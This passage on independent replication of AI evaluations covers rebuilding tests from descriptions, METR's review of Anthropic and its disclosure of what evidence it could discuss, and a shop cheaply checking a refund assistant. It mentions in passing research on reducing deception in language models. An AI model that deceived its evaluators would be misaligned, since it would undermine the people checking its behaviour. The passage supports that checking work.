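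An outside re-run can catch mistakes that the original team no longer notices. Running the same code again shows whether the score is repeatable, but it also repeats any fault in the code. Rebuilding the test from its description takes longer but can expose those faults. METR's study of Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work, and although METR had records and interviews, it did not ask to try the unreleased models.

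Outside reviewers can still tell readers how secrecy affected their work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For an earlier risk report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could see how its assessment had changed, even though they could not inspect everything it was based on.

The shop can decide whether to release a new version of its assistant without an outside organisation. Fifty new refund cases would cost it only about $310. An employee who had not worked on the instructions could write them, run both versions under a plan agreed in advance, and read every transcript in which the versions disagreed. A research group that claims to have reduced deception in language models generally is asking strangers to rely on its result, so it has a stronger reason to pay for a re-run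 by people it does not employ.
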